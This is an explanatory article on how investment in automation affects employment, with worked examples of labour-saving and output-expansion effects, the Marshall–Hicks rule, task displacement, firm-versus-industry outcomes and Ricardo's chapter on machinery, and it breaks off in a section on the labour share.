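# Investment in automation and employment: more output against fewer workers per unit

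## The two effects and how they add up to a change in jobs

Automation is the use of machines and software to do tasks that people would otherwise do, such as welding cars or answering customers' questions. When a firm invests in automation, each unit of output takes less labour. This labour-saving effect reduces employment. The firm also tends to produce and sell more, and this output-expansion effect raises employment. Whether the firm ends up with more or fewer workers depends on which effect is larger, and economists still disagree about which has usually been larger.

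The labour-saving effect has worried people for centuries. According to *The Effects of Automation on Labor Demand*, a survey of recent research by Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022), William Lee met rejection and threats after he invented a machine for knitting stockings in 1589. The Luddites rose against the weaving loom in 1811 and 1812, and in 1930 John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment". Steam and electricity did not bring the mass joblessness that people feared, but the debate continued. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, which tractors first made less important and then unnecessary. Autor and Salomons (2017) open *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?* with this comparison. They write that the textbook answer to the title's question is no, but that the answer from much recent theory is "maybe".

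### The terms

Automation capital means machines and software that do tasks people used to do, such as robots, computer-controlled machine tools and AI systems. Other capital, such as a better lamp over a workbench, may well make a worker faster but does none of the work. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) builds its theory on this distinction. It treats making a shirt as a series of tasks, from design through spinning, weaving and dyeing to accounting and sales. People do some of these tasks and capital does others, and automation is technology that lets capital do tasks that used to need people.

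Output is what a plant, a firm or an economy produces in a given period. For a plant with one product, it is the number of units made. For anything larger, statisticians add up money values and remove the effect of price changes. They also have to avoid counting the same thing twice, since the steel in a car is part of the output of both the steelworks and the car plant. They usually do this by measuring value added, which is a producer's sales minus the cost of the materials, energy and services it bought from others.

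Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Office of Productivity and Technology, which compiles the official US figures, uses hours. It lists many reasons why labour productivity can rise, including better skills, better management, larger scale and more bought-in materials, so a rise does not prove that firms invested in automation. The same statistics measure employment as the number of jobs, so a person with two jobs is counted twice.

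The labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers as pay. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If a one per cent price cut brings two per cent more sales, the elasticity is 2.

### The arithmetic

One equation ties these quantities together:

employment = output ÷ output per worker

By definition, employment equals output divided by output per worker, or labour productivity. For small changes, employment growth is therefore roughly output growth minus labour productivity growth.

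Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers who make 100 units each, or 100,000 in all. New machines raise output to 150 units per worker. Labour productivity rises by half, and the labour needed for each unit falls by a third. If the plant still made 100,000 units, it would need only 667 workers, so the labour-saving effect on its own removes 333 jobs. The net change in jobs also depends on how many units the plant now makes and sells.

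| Units after the investment | Workers needed | Labour-saving effect | Output-expansion effect | Net change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 667 | −333 | 0 | −333 |
| 120,000 | 800 | −333 | +133 | −200 |
| 150,000 | 1,000 | −333 | +333 | 0 |
| 180,000 | 1,200 | −333 | +533 | +200 |

Employment stays the same only if output grows by the same percentage as output per worker. If automation raises a plant's output per worker by 50 per cent but its output grows by only 20 per cent, its workforce shrinks by 20 per cent.

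Subtracting the percentage growth in output per worker from the percentage growth in output is inaccurate for changes this large. It gives 20 minus 50, a 30 per cent fall in jobs, but the true fall is 20 per cent. Subtraction is accurate enough for a single year in a whole economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that US nonfarm businesses produced 2.5 per cent more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, with output per hour up 2.2 per cent and hours worked up 0.2 per cent. The subtraction here gives 0.3 per cent, and the difference is due to rounding.

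Total hours can also fall without a fall in jobs. At 120,000 units the plant needs the labour of 800 people on a 40-hour week, which 1,000 people on a 32-hour week could also supply. Nobody would lose a job, but everybody would lose a fifth of their wages unless hourly pay rose.

### Why the equation cannot give the cause

The table is not a reliable way to forecast jobs, because the machines can themselves change output. If productivity is expected to rise by half and the market is growing by 20 per cent, the table gives a loss of one job in five, but this assumes that output would have been the same without the machines.

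Suppose the plant had not invested, and a cheaper rival had taken so many of its customers that it sold only 70,000 units. At the old 100 units per worker, it would have kept 700 workers. With the machines it sells 120,000 units and keeps 800. Employment fell by 200 after the investment, yet the investment saved 100 jobs. The opposite can also happen. In a boom, the plant might have sold 150,000 units with the old equipment, which would have required 1,500 workers. With the new equipment it sells 180,000 units and employs 1,200. Employment rose by 200, but the plant has 300 fewer jobs than it would have had without the investment. The equation holds in all of these cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

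Higher productivity often causes output to grow, mainly by lowering costs. If a worker costs $300 a day and makes 100 units, the labour in each unit costs $3; at 150 units it costs $2. If the machines add less than $1 to the cost of each unit, the owner can cut the price and still come out ahead, and competition will probably force a cut. How much more buyers then purchase depends on the price elasticity of demand. Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) models a competitive industry in which the price falls in step with the labour needed per unit. That industry gains jobs if the elasticity is above 1 and loses them if it is below. Bessen adds that new technology can raise demand without a price cut, through better quality, more customisation or faster delivery. A machine that cuts to finer tolerances may also raise output by letting the plant make a part it could not make before.

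Causation also runs the other way, because larger scale can raise output per worker without new technology, and firms that expect to sell more tend to buy machines. A simple comparison of firms that invested with firms that did not will therefore mix the effect of the machines with the effect of sales growth that the owners already expected. Much of the research in this field looks for cases where something other than expected sales, such as a tax change, prompted the investment.

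### Two meanings of "productivity"

The word "productivity" causes confusion in this literature because it is linked to both effects. Gains in labour productivity are the source of the labour-saving effect. The plant could manage with 667 people because each produced 150 units instead of 100. But when economists write about the "productivity effect" of automation, they mean the output-expansion effect, which adds jobs and is the column with the plus signs in the table. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term for the extra demand for labour that arises because automation raises value added, and contrast it with a "displacement effect", the loss of workers' tasks to capital. *Automation*, Restrepo's 2023 review of the field, uses the same pair of terms and traces the productivity effect to lower costs.

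Even careful work can confuse the two senses of "productivity effect". *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and wages, defines the effect in the usual way, as lower costs, more output and higher demand for labour. It then gives measured gains in output per worker as the real-world counterpart. Such gains may well lower costs and raise sales, but if sales stay flat, they mean fewer jobs.

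The "displacement effect" is close but not identical to the "labour-saving effect", because Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate in money. They start from the fact that the wage bill equals value added multiplied by the labour share. Suppose that before the investment the plant makes 100,000 units, each adding $600 of value, and pays each of its 1,000 workers $36,000 a year. Value added is $60 million, the wage bill is $36 million and the labour share is 60 per cent. After the investment, competition lowers value added to $500 a unit, and the same number of workers make 150,000 units on the same pay. Value added is now $75 million and the labour share is 48 per cent. Value added has risen by a quarter and the labour share has fallen by a fifth, which leaves the wage bill at exactly $36 million.

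Nobody in that plant lost a job or any pay, yet labour's share fell. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, automation always lowers the labour share of the industry where it happens, but it can raise or lower the wage bill. A falling labour share is therefore not evidence of falling employment. A change in the wage bill can come from pay, headcount or both.

### Plant, firm, industry, region, country

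Much of the disagreement in the evidence arises because researchers measure different things and give them the same name. In the earlier example, a plant automates and reaches 180,000 units. Suppose it has one rival, which also began with 1,000 workers and 100,000 units. If lower prices enlarge the market from 200,000 units to 220,000, the rival, which still uses the old equipment, is left with 40,000 units and 400 workers. The automated plant has gained 200 jobs, but employment in the industry has fallen from 2,000 to 1,600.

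The number a study reports depends on where its author draws the boundary. A study of plants would find that automation created 200 jobs, while a study of the industry would find that it destroyed 400. If both plants belong to one company, which moved production to the better site, the company also loses 400 jobs. If they are in different regions, one region gains 200 jobs and the other loses 600. If the rival is abroad, the home country gains 200 jobs and the other country loses 600. Economists call growth at a rival's expense business stealing. If all 80,000 units had been new demand and the rival had lost no sales, the industry would also have gained 200 jobs.

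Theories also differ over where the job losses occur. Aghion and colleagues sort them into two groups. In the first, the firm that automates sheds workers, and new jobs come later from elsewhere in the economy, for instance because lower wages encourage the creation of new work. In the second, the automating firm grows because it can offer the same quality at a lower price, and its competitors shrink. The two views can predict the same national total but opposite changes in employment at the automating firm. Aghion and colleagues favour the second, partly because of their own work on French firms.

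Autor and Salomons (2020), in *Is Automation Labor Share-Displacing?*, point out that when machines replace workers in one industry, the industries that trade with it may grow, and activity may shift between industries. A study of the automating industry alone would miss these changes. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the shift between industries the composition effect, and it adds to the demand for labour when activity moves towards industries with a higher labour share. They give the example of the United States between about 1850 and 1870, when horse-drawn reapers and harvesters helped cut the labour share in agriculture from 33 to 17 per cent. But activity was moving into industry, where the labour share was much higher, and the country's total demand for labour rose.

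The official measure of output depends on the level being studied. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses value added for the whole business sector, but for most single industries it uses "sectoral output", which leaves out only what producers in that industry sell to each other. If car makers stop pressing their own door panels and buy them from a metalworking firm, car output per hour rises and car jobs fall without any automation, because the jobs have moved to metalworking. Value added for the whole economy would hardly change. Regional figures have a separate problem, since part of a US state's economy may lie across its border.

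### The scale of the investment

No single statistic covers all automation capital. The best count is of industrial robots, and the latest figures are in the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). About 5 million robots were at work in factories in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, up 11 per cent, with 59 per cent of them in China. The federation, a trade body, forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

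These totals cover only industrial robots, which the federation, following the international standard, defines as reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulators that move in at least three axes under automatic control. This definition excludes computer-controlled lathes and all software. Robots that work outside factories, for example in warehouses, are counted separately.

The federation also publishes robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. In its November 2026 figures, the world average was 152 and South Korea had 1,066. Density is an imperfect measure of investment because it also rises when manufacturing employment falls. A country that closes its least automated factories will raise its density without buying any robots.

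Some new robots take over work from older robots rather than from people. The number of robots in use rose 9 per cent to 5 million, a net gain of roughly 400,000. More than 600,000 were installed, so around a third of the new robots must have replaced old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a "deepening" of automation, in which no worker loses a task because a better machine does what a machine was already doing.

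## When automation raises employment in a firm or industry

Whether automation adds jobs depends largely on how much it cuts costs and how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. If we assume for now that wages stay the same, firms can hire as many people as they want, and competition makes them pass on all savings in their prices, we can calculate how elastic demand must be for employment to grow. The answer depends on whether the investment makes workers faster, makes machines cheaper, or moves tasks from people to machines.

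### When each worker produces more

Take an industry whose only cost is labour, and let output per worker rise by 1 per cent. Each unit now costs about 1 per cent less to make, so its price falls by about 1 per cent, and sales rise by 1 per cent times the price elasticity of demand. But each unit also needs 1 per cent less labour. The balance is:

percentage change in employment = (demand elasticity − 1) × percentage change in output per worker

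Jobs grow only if the elasticity of demand is above 1, as in Bessen's model. If labour is the only cost, everything buyers spend on the product goes to wages. At a fixed wage, employment then rises only if total spending rises, and a price cut raises total spending only if sales rise by a larger percentage than the price falls.

In the previous section's example, new machines raised a plant's output from 100 to 150 units per worker. If labour were the only cost, the price would fall by a third. With a constant demand elasticity of 2, the plant would sell 225,000 units instead of 100,000 and employ 1,500 people instead of 1,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would sell about 122,500 units and employ 816 people.

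Blien and Sanner (2014), in *Technological progress and employment*, trace this rule back at least to the economist Hans Neisser in 1942. Blien, Ludewig and Rossen (2023), in *Contradictory effects of technological change across developed countries*, prove that it also holds when firms use capital, provided the technology raises the output of any given mix of workers and machines by the same percentage. Bessen argues that the elasticity falls as a product becomes cheap and buyers have most of what they want.

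### When machines get cheaper

Firms make many investments because machines have become cheaper, for example through a tax break or a fall in computer prices. The effect on employment depends partly on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which producers raise the ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital and output stays the same. If every truck needs one driver, the elasticity is zero, because a cheaper truck does not reduce the number of drivers per truck. If workers and machines are interchangeable, it is infinite.

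Suppose that capital accounts for 30 per cent of an industry's costs and labour for 70 per cent. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and the price of capital falls by 20 per cent. Two things happen:

- Firms use more capital and less labour for each unit, which economists call the substitution effect. The ratio of capital to labour rises by 0.5 times 20, or 10 per cent. Firms can keep output constant by using 7 per cent more capital and 3 per cent less labour, since 30 per cent of 7 equals 70 per cent of 3. Labour per unit therefore falls by 3 per cent.
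- Firms sell more, which is the scale effect. The cost of each unit falls by 30 per cent of 20, or 6 per cent. If the demand elasticity is 1.5, sales rise by 9 per cent, and so does the labour that firms need at any given mix.

Employment rises by 9 minus 3, or 6 per cent. If the demand elasticity were only 0.2, sales would rise by 1.2 per cent and employment would fall by 1.8 per cent. In general:

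percentage change in employment = capital's cost share × (elasticity of substitution − demand elasticity) × percentage change in capital's price

This is the Marshall–Hicks rule, named after the British economists Alfred Marshall and John Hicks, who developed the theory behind it in 1890 and 1932. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, counts it among the most important results in the theory of labour demand. Marshall wanted to explain why demand for some inputs barely responds to their price. One of his conditions, which St John (2025) quotes in *Elasticity of Demand for Factor Inputs*, is that demand for the finished product should be "stiff and inelastic". The same condition limits the jobs that cheaper machines can create, because a price cut then adds few sales.

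By this rule, cheaper capital raises employment whenever the demand elasticity is above the elasticity of substitution, even if the demand elasticity is below 1. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution are below 1. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, put it at 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole, with a slight decline since 1970. Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, cite one review that settled on 0.4 to 0.6 and a later one whose average fell from 0.9 to 0.3 after a correction for journals' preference for striking results. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.6, an industry with a demand elasticity of 0.8 would gain jobs if machines became cheaper but lose jobs if its workers became more productive.

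An industry's elasticity of substitution also differs from that of its plants. When capital becomes cheaper, plants that use a lot of it can cut their prices the most, and they take customers from plants that rely on labour. The industry becomes more capital-intensive even if no plant changes its methods. An earlier draft of *Micro Data and Macro Technology* shows that the industry's elasticity is a weighted average of the plants' elasticity of substitution and the elasticity of demand.

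The rule is exact only for small changes in price. According to *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand*, Hicks made a slip in deriving his formula by treating the cost shares as independent of the elasticity of substitution. In the example, capital's share drops from 30 to 27.7 per cent after the price fall. With constant elasticities, the exact results are a gain of 6.6 per cent instead of 6 and a loss of 1.9 per cent instead of 1.8, so the error is small even when the price falls by 20 per cent.

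With more than two inputs, the elasticity of substitution between machines and one group of workers can be negative. A firm that buys more machines may then need more operators for the same output, perhaps because it cuts back on another kind of labour. Curtis and colleagues apply this broader form of the Marshall–Hicks rule to a US tax break and attribute 90 per cent of its effect on factories' production jobs to scale.

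### When machines take over tasks

The Marshall–Hicks rule works well for a fall in the price of machines that firms already use. Automation in the strict sense moves work from people to machines, which affects jobs more directly. Restrepo's review of the field contains a formula for this effect, and the simplest version is easy to derive.

Suppose a product needs its tasks in fixed proportions. A car, for example, needs a certain number of welds, and its maker will not add more just because welding has become cheaper. Suppose also that machines take over a fraction d of the tasks that workers do.

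1. Each unit needs less labour, by the fraction d.
2. The firm saves money on those tasks. The saving per unit is d, times labour's share of costs, times the percentage by which the machines are cheaper than the workers at those tasks.
3. The price falls by the same percentage as the cost, and sales rise by that percentage times the demand elasticity.

Adding the rise in sales to the fall in labour per unit gives:

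percentage change in employment ≈ d × (demand elasticity × labour's cost share × cost saving on those tasks − 1)

Suppose machines take over 10 per cent of the tasks and do them 30 per cent more cheaply, and labour accounts for 60 per cent of costs. The cost of each unit falls by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 1.8 per cent, and each unit needs 10 per cent less labour. If the demand elasticity is 2, sales rise by 3.6 per cent and jobs fall by 6.8 per cent. If it is 8, sales rise by 14.4 per cent and jobs rise by 3 per cent.

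The break-even elasticity in this example is 1 divided by 0.6 × 0.3, or about 5.6, which is far above 1. Even if the machines were free, it would be about 1.7, because workers account for only 60 per cent of costs and a saving on their wages cuts the price less than proportionately. It falls to 1 only if the machines are free and labour is the only cost, which is the same threshold as in an industry where each worker produces more.

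Lower costs alone therefore do not determine whether employment rises or falls. If the same firm had cut its costs by 1.8 per cent because the machines it already used became cheaper, its employment would have risen by 3.6 per cent, assuming fixed proportions and a demand elasticity of 2. When the saving comes from automating a tenth of the workers' tasks, employment falls by 6.4 per cent. Both savings have what Restrepo calls a scale effect, but only automation also has a displacement effect.

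Sales can also be a misleading guide to employment. At an elasticity of 2, the automating firm sells 3.6 per cent more units at a price 1.8 per cent lower, so its revenue grows by about 1.8 per cent while its workforce shrinks.

The example simplifies by assuming that a firm uses tasks in fixed proportions. If the firm can instead use more of the tasks that machines have made cheaper and fewer of the tasks that people still do, the break-even elasticity rises by the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the break-even rises from 5.6 to about 6.1.

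### So-so automation

The cost saving matters so much in this formula because it is the only source of extra sales, while the loss of tasks is the same whether the saving is large or small. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that replace workers but are barely cheaper or better than them "so-so technologies", and argue that these threaten jobs and wages more than brilliant machines do. Their example is automated customer service, which has replaced staff but which people generally consider poor, so it has probably not raised productivity much.

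The table applies the formula to a firm where machines take over 10 per cent of the workers' tasks and labour accounts for 60 per cent of costs.

| Saving on the automated tasks | Change in jobs, demand elasticity 0.5 | Change in jobs, demand elasticity 2 | Change in jobs, demand elasticity 8 | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −9.9% | −9.6% | −8.6% | 56 |
| 30% | −9.1% | −6.4% | +4.4% | 5.6 |
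| 60% | −8.2% | −2.8% | +18.8% | 2.8 |

A machine that saves the firm 3 per cent eliminates nearly a tenth of its jobs at any realistic elasticity of demand. The machine is still worth buying because it saves money, and the firm has no reason to count the lost jobs against it.

The wage also affects the saving. Suppose a machine can do a batch of work for $9. It saves 10 per cent where a worker costs $10 for the same batch, and 40 per cent where the worker costs $15. If labour's share of costs is 60 per cent in both places, the break-even elasticity is about 17 in the low-wage case and about 4 in the high-wage case. The same machine can therefore reduce employment in a low-wage country and raise it in a high-wage one.

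Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation appears to have done more for employment in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States. The workforce in those three countries is ageing fast, and production workers are scarce. This explanation is a conjecture, and the countries differ from the United States in many other ways. Acemoglu and Restrepo also apply the idea to the historian H. J. Habakkuk's argument that scarce labour helped the American economy to grow faster than Britain's in the nineteenth century. In their version, scarcity encouraged automation, and high wages meant that each machine saved a lot in labour costs.

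### Why a firm can gain jobs while its industry loses them

A demand elasticity of 8 is implausible for a whole industry but quite possible for one firm. A single bakery that cuts its prices can draw customers from the bakery next door, but if every bakery cuts its prices, sales grow only if people eat more bread or buy less of something else.

In the limiting case of perfect competition, a firm can sell as much as it wants at the market price. The demand it faces is infinitely elastic, so any rise in productivity makes it want to expand. Angrist (2017), in the MIT lecture notes *Notes on Labor Demand*, explains that entry by new firms drives the price down to cost in the long run. Market demand at that price then determines how much the industry produces, but the theory does not determine the size of any one firm.

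Estimates for industries are much lower than 8. Blien and colleagues estimated demand elasticities for ten broad industries in manufacturing, mining and construction in eight European countries and the United States, using data that covered at most 1970 to 2015. The average was about 0.2, and country averages ranged from 0.04 in the Netherlands to 0.32 in Germany. These numbers are rough, because a broad industry with inelastic demand can contain smaller ones with elastic demand, and in one version of the estimates textile sales rise with the price.

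The employment estimates in the same study only partly fit the theory. With an elasticity of 0.2, a 1 per cent rise in productivity should cut an industry's employment by 0.8 per cent. Blien and colleagues estimated a cut of 0.14 per cent, less than a fifth of that.

Automation can raise employment in a firm while lowering it in the industry. In a hypothetical industry, ten firms each sell 100,000 units and employ 1,000 people. Demand for the industry's product has a price elasticity of 0.2, but each firm faces an elasticity of 8. One firm automates a tenth of its workers' tasks, as above, and cuts its price by 1.8 per cent. It sells 14,400 more units. The average price in the industry falls by only 0.18 per cent, so the whole market grows by about 360 units, and the other 14,040 come from the nine rivals. The automating firm now needs 1,030 workers, 30 more than before, but its rivals need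 140 fewer between them, so the industry loses 110 jobs.

If all ten firms automate, none can undercut the others. The market grows by 0.36 per cent, each firm needs about 903 workers, and the industry loses about 970 of its 10,000 jobs.

When only one of the firms has automated, its workforce is up by 3 per cent and the average rival's is down by 1.6 per cent. The difference of 4.6 percentage points overstates the jobs that automation creates, because customers who move to the automating firm count twice, as its gain and as its rivals' loss.

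Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms between 2010 and 2015, of which 598 bought industrial robots. Total hours worked grew by about 11 per cent more at the firms that bought robots than at otherwise similar firms. But firms whose competitors bought robots lost jobs, and with the two effects combined, a rise of 20 percentage points in robot adoption was associated with a 3.2 per cent fall in industry employment.

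Job growth at an automating firm may not come from automation. Curtis and colleagues assume a demand elasticity of 3.5 for the typical US factory and try values from 2 to 5. At 3.5, a plant that automated a tenth of its workers' tasks and saved 30 per cent on them would lose about 3.7 per cent of its jobs, even if its rivals did nothing. So when a study finds large job gains at automating firms, either the savings were large, or demand was very elastic, or the firms were going to grow anyway. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) find evidence for the third explanation in French firms' imports of industrial robots from 1994 to 2013. Rising demand led firms both to import robots and to hire, but firms lost jobs when their exposure to automation rose for reasons unrelated to demand.

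Economists also disagree about how much an industry's elasticity matters for a country's total employment. Blien and colleagues argue that it matters a great deal, and that differences in elasticities and in the mix of industries help explain why some countries have more people in work than others. Restrepo thinks this emphasis is misplaced. In his model, the elasticity determines how much activity moves between firms or industries, which has no clear effect on total employment. The total depends instead on how much productivity rises and how easily displaced workers can move to other work. The two views differ mainly over what happens to people who leave a shrinking industry, which industry data cannot show.

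### When firms keep the savings

All of these results assume that buyers get the whole saving. A firm with few rivals may keep some of it as profit.

Market power changes the result only if the firm uses some of its cost saving to widen its margin. A firm that always charges 20 per cent more than its costs still cuts its price by 10 per cent when its costs fall by 10 per cent. But a monopolist with a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per unit maximises its profit by passing on exactly half of any saving.

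If buyers get only half of the cost saving, sales rise half as much and the break-even elasticity doubles. It goes from 1 to 2 for the industry where each worker produces more, and from 5.6 to about 11 for the firm that automates a tenth of its tasks. If that firm does not cut its price at all, the machines add no sales through this route, and the firm loses a tenth of its jobs however elastic demand is. Its owners will spend or invest the extra profit, but most of the jobs this supports will be in other firms.

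### When firms cannot find workers

The formulas also assume that firms can hire as many workers as they want at the going wage. Hamermesh points out that if labour is in limited supply, employment cannot rise by as much as the formulas imply.

A labour shortage can also prevent automation from causing job losses. Suppose a plant wants 1,100 workers but can find only 1,000. It automates a tenth of its tasks, and the number of workers it wants falls by 6.4 per cent, to about 1,030. The plant still employs 1,000 people but has about 30 vacancies instead of 100. If demand for its product had been elastic enough for automation to raise the number of workers it wanted, employment would also have stayed at 1,000, because the plant could not find more.

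Firms that are short of workers can offer higher pay, which raises their costs and reverses part of the price cut. Blien and colleagues include this in their model by letting wages rise as unemployment falls. This weakens the effect of technology on jobs in both directions, since wages also fall where jobs disappear, which saves some of them. The break-even elasticity is still 1, so flexible wages change the size of the gain or loss but not its direction.

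### When the investment is for a new product

The machines discussed so far make the same product at a lower cost. Firms also buy machines to make something they could not make before. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022), in *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, call the first kind of investment "process" and the second "product". Investment in a robot can be either, depending on how the firm uses it.

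One Finnish firm that researchers visited makes pistons for industrial engines. It bought a computer-controlled machine tool, a robot arm, a measuring device and new software, and could then make larger and more effective pistons that its old equipment could not produce. Its revenue and employment both grew because the investment brought in new orders, which took more workers to fill. The firm did not need to cut its prices, so the elasticity conditions do not apply.

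A single investment can both automate work and introduce a new product. If the automation alone would have cut a firm's jobs by 6.4 per cent, a new product that adds more than about 6.4 per cent to the firm's need for labour will leave it with a larger workforce.

Process and product investment should affect a firm's accounts differently. Process investment raises productivity, and prices fall if it cuts costs. If it also automates tasks, labour's share of value added falls. Product investment raises revenue and employment, and prices rise if the new product is better. In the model that Hirvonen and colleagues use, product investment does not raise the average firm's productivity or profit margin, because firms pay to develop a new product before they know how well they can make it, and they keep entering the market until the expected profit is zero.

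Production volume affects which kind of investment a firm makes. If a robot cell costs $100,000 a year to run and saves $1 a unit, it pays for itself only at more than 100,000 units a year. A cement or steel works can spread that cost over its output, but a workshop that makes parts in batches of fifty cannot. The need to change a product often also discourages process investment. One manufacturer told Hirvonen and colleagues that it could automate its assembly line, but that doing so would tie it to one model and one set of parts, which it had to update often to keep its customers.

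In data on Finnish manufacturers between 1994 and 2018, 91 per cent of the technology projects in firms' subsidy applications were classed as product projects. That figure probably overstates how many involved new products. It includes projects whose stated aim was growth or access to new markets, which a firm could pursue with its existing product, and firms applying for subsidies have good reason to write about growth. Still, only about 20 per cent of firms in a separate survey said that lower labour costs were an important aim of their innovations, which supports the general picture.

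New products, like lower prices, can take customers from existing products. Finnish firms that won the subsidies introduced more products than firms that did not, but they also dropped more. Some of the new work therefore probably replaced old work in the same firm. A better piston can also take orders from other piston makers.

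## How the rest of the economy can make up for lost jobs, in theory

The British economist David Ricardo believed for years that machines could not reduce a country's demand for labour. He reasoned that if machines quadrupled the output of stockings and demand only doubled, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners would use it to employ people making something else. He later changed his mind, and in 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. It includes a numerical example in which an owner brings in a machine at no loss to himself and more than half of his workers lose their jobs.

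### Ricardo's example

A capitalist produces food and other necessities with a capital of £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 is a stock of necessities used to pay the workers for a year. By the end of the year the workers have produced necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 stock and leaves a profit of £2,000.

One year the owner has half of his workers build a machine. He still pays £13,000 in wages, so nobody loses a job that year. By the end he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 for himself, which leaves £5,500 to pay workers the following year.

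| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | – | £7,500 |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Yearly profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Yearly output of necessities | £15,000 | £7,500 |

The owner is as rich as before, but he can pay 58 per cent fewer workers at the old wage. Ricardo concluded that workers were right to think machinery often harmed them.

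The example works only if the owner pays for the machine from the wage fund and total output then falls. Piva and Vivarelli (2017), in *Technological Change and Employment*, note that the economist Paul Samuelson later proved mathematically that this can happen, but they think it extremely unlikely that a technical advance would lower total output. Ricardo also qualified the example, writing that inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect how owners use new savings. If the owner had paid for the machine out of several years' profits, the wage fund would have stayed at £13,000 and nobody would have lost a job, although workers would have missed out on the jobs those savings could have created. Ricardo therefore expected the demand for labour to keep growing, but more slowly than capital.

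He also expected the jobs to come back after a sudden change, because cheaper goods would let owners save more. With his figures, if the owner saves half of his £2,000 profit each year, reinvests the 10 per cent these savings earn, and spends it all on wages, the wage fund is back at £13,000 after about six years. If half the new money goes into more machines, this takes almost ten years.

In another of Ricardo's cases, workers lose out even though output rises. A farmer with a hundred men finds that the food for fifty of them could feed horses instead, and that the horses would produce more. If he switches, the food that supported those fifty men goes to the horses. Ricardo still opposed any discouragement of machinery, because owners would take their capital abroad and it would then employ nobody at home.

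### Jobs from the money that machines save

Karl Marx used the name "compensation theory" for the classical economists' argument that market forces create new work for people replaced by machines. In this argument, the money a firm saves on wages goes to other people, who can spend it. A factory might dismiss workers who earned $1 million a year, pay $700,000 a year for machines, and use the other $300,000 to lower its prices. The dismissed workers have $1 million less to spend, the machine suppliers have $700,000 more and the customers have $300,000 more, so the total available to spend is the same. Whether the jobs come back depends on whether people spend this money, what they buy and how soon.

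Some of the $700,000 pays people to build, install and repair the machines. Marx objected that a machine is profitable only if it takes far fewer workers to make than it replaces. Even if the suppliers spent the whole $700,000 on wages, they could hire only 70 people at the old pay for every 100 that the factory dismissed. They could hire more only at lower pay, perhaps in another country. Many of these jobs are also temporary, and the current work on building data centres may prove to be temporary too. If factories buy 1,000 machines over two years and each lasts ten years, the makers build 500 a year during the boom and then about 100 a year as replacements. According to Piva and Vivarelli, new machines usually replace worn-out ones, which creates no extra work for their makers.

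Lower prices leave customers with money for other things, such as restaurant meals or holidays. Ricardo agreed with Adam Smith that the stomach limits the desire for food but nothing limits the desire for comforts. Thomas Malthus and John Stuart Mill pointed out that dismissed workers cut their spending at once, so the shops around the factory may lose trade before lower prices have created any elsewhere. John Maynard Keynes's theory adds that people and firms may hold on to their money when they are pessimistic, which reduces total spending. A central bank can counter this by cutting interest rates, but this takes time.

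Delays in finding new work matter even if every displaced worker eventually finds a job, because firms keep introducing new machines. If automation displaces 2 per cent of the workforce each year and a displaced worker needs six months to find a job, 1 per cent of the workforce is unemployed for this reason at any time. If the search takes two years, the share is 4 per cent.

When competition is slow to bring prices down, the factory's owners keep the $300,000 as profit for a while. Ricardo expected owners to invest such profits and so employ more people. But they may instead wait for better times, invest abroad or buy more labour-saving machines. Marx thought that as capital grew, owners would spend an ever larger share of it on machinery rather than wages. If owners spend the profits on themselves, the number of jobs created depends on what they buy. Ricardo observed that a landlord who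 spends his income on servants employs many more people than one who buys fine furniture.

If none of this creates enough work, wages may fall as dismissed workers compete for the remaining jobs, which makes it worthwhile for firms to hire more people. This can restore employment without any new demand, but it also cuts the pay of people who never lost their jobs. Workers also spend less when their pay falls, and employers who expect weaker sales may not hire. Vivarelli (2007), in *Innovation and Employment*, adds that firms seldom return to an old method just because labour has become cheaper, since each technical improvement builds on the last. Minimum wages and long contracts can delay or prevent the fall in pay.

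Rising wages can also help. In the 1950s and 1960s, unions won their members a share of the gains from new machinery. Members spent it on mass-produced goods, which created more jobs. Piva and Vivarelli think this mechanism has become much weaker because competition in the labour market now plays a larger part in setting pay.

Vivarelli considers new products the most powerful source of new jobs, though they often displace older products. Digital music files replaced compact discs, which had replaced vinyl records. New products also differ greatly in how much work they create, and Vivarelli judges that the car created much more than the home computer.

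### Tasks and the labour share in a whole economy

Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory of tasks also applies to a whole country, where value added is gross domestic product (GDP). Automation raises GDP but lowers the labour share, because the income from the automated tasks goes to the owners of the machines.

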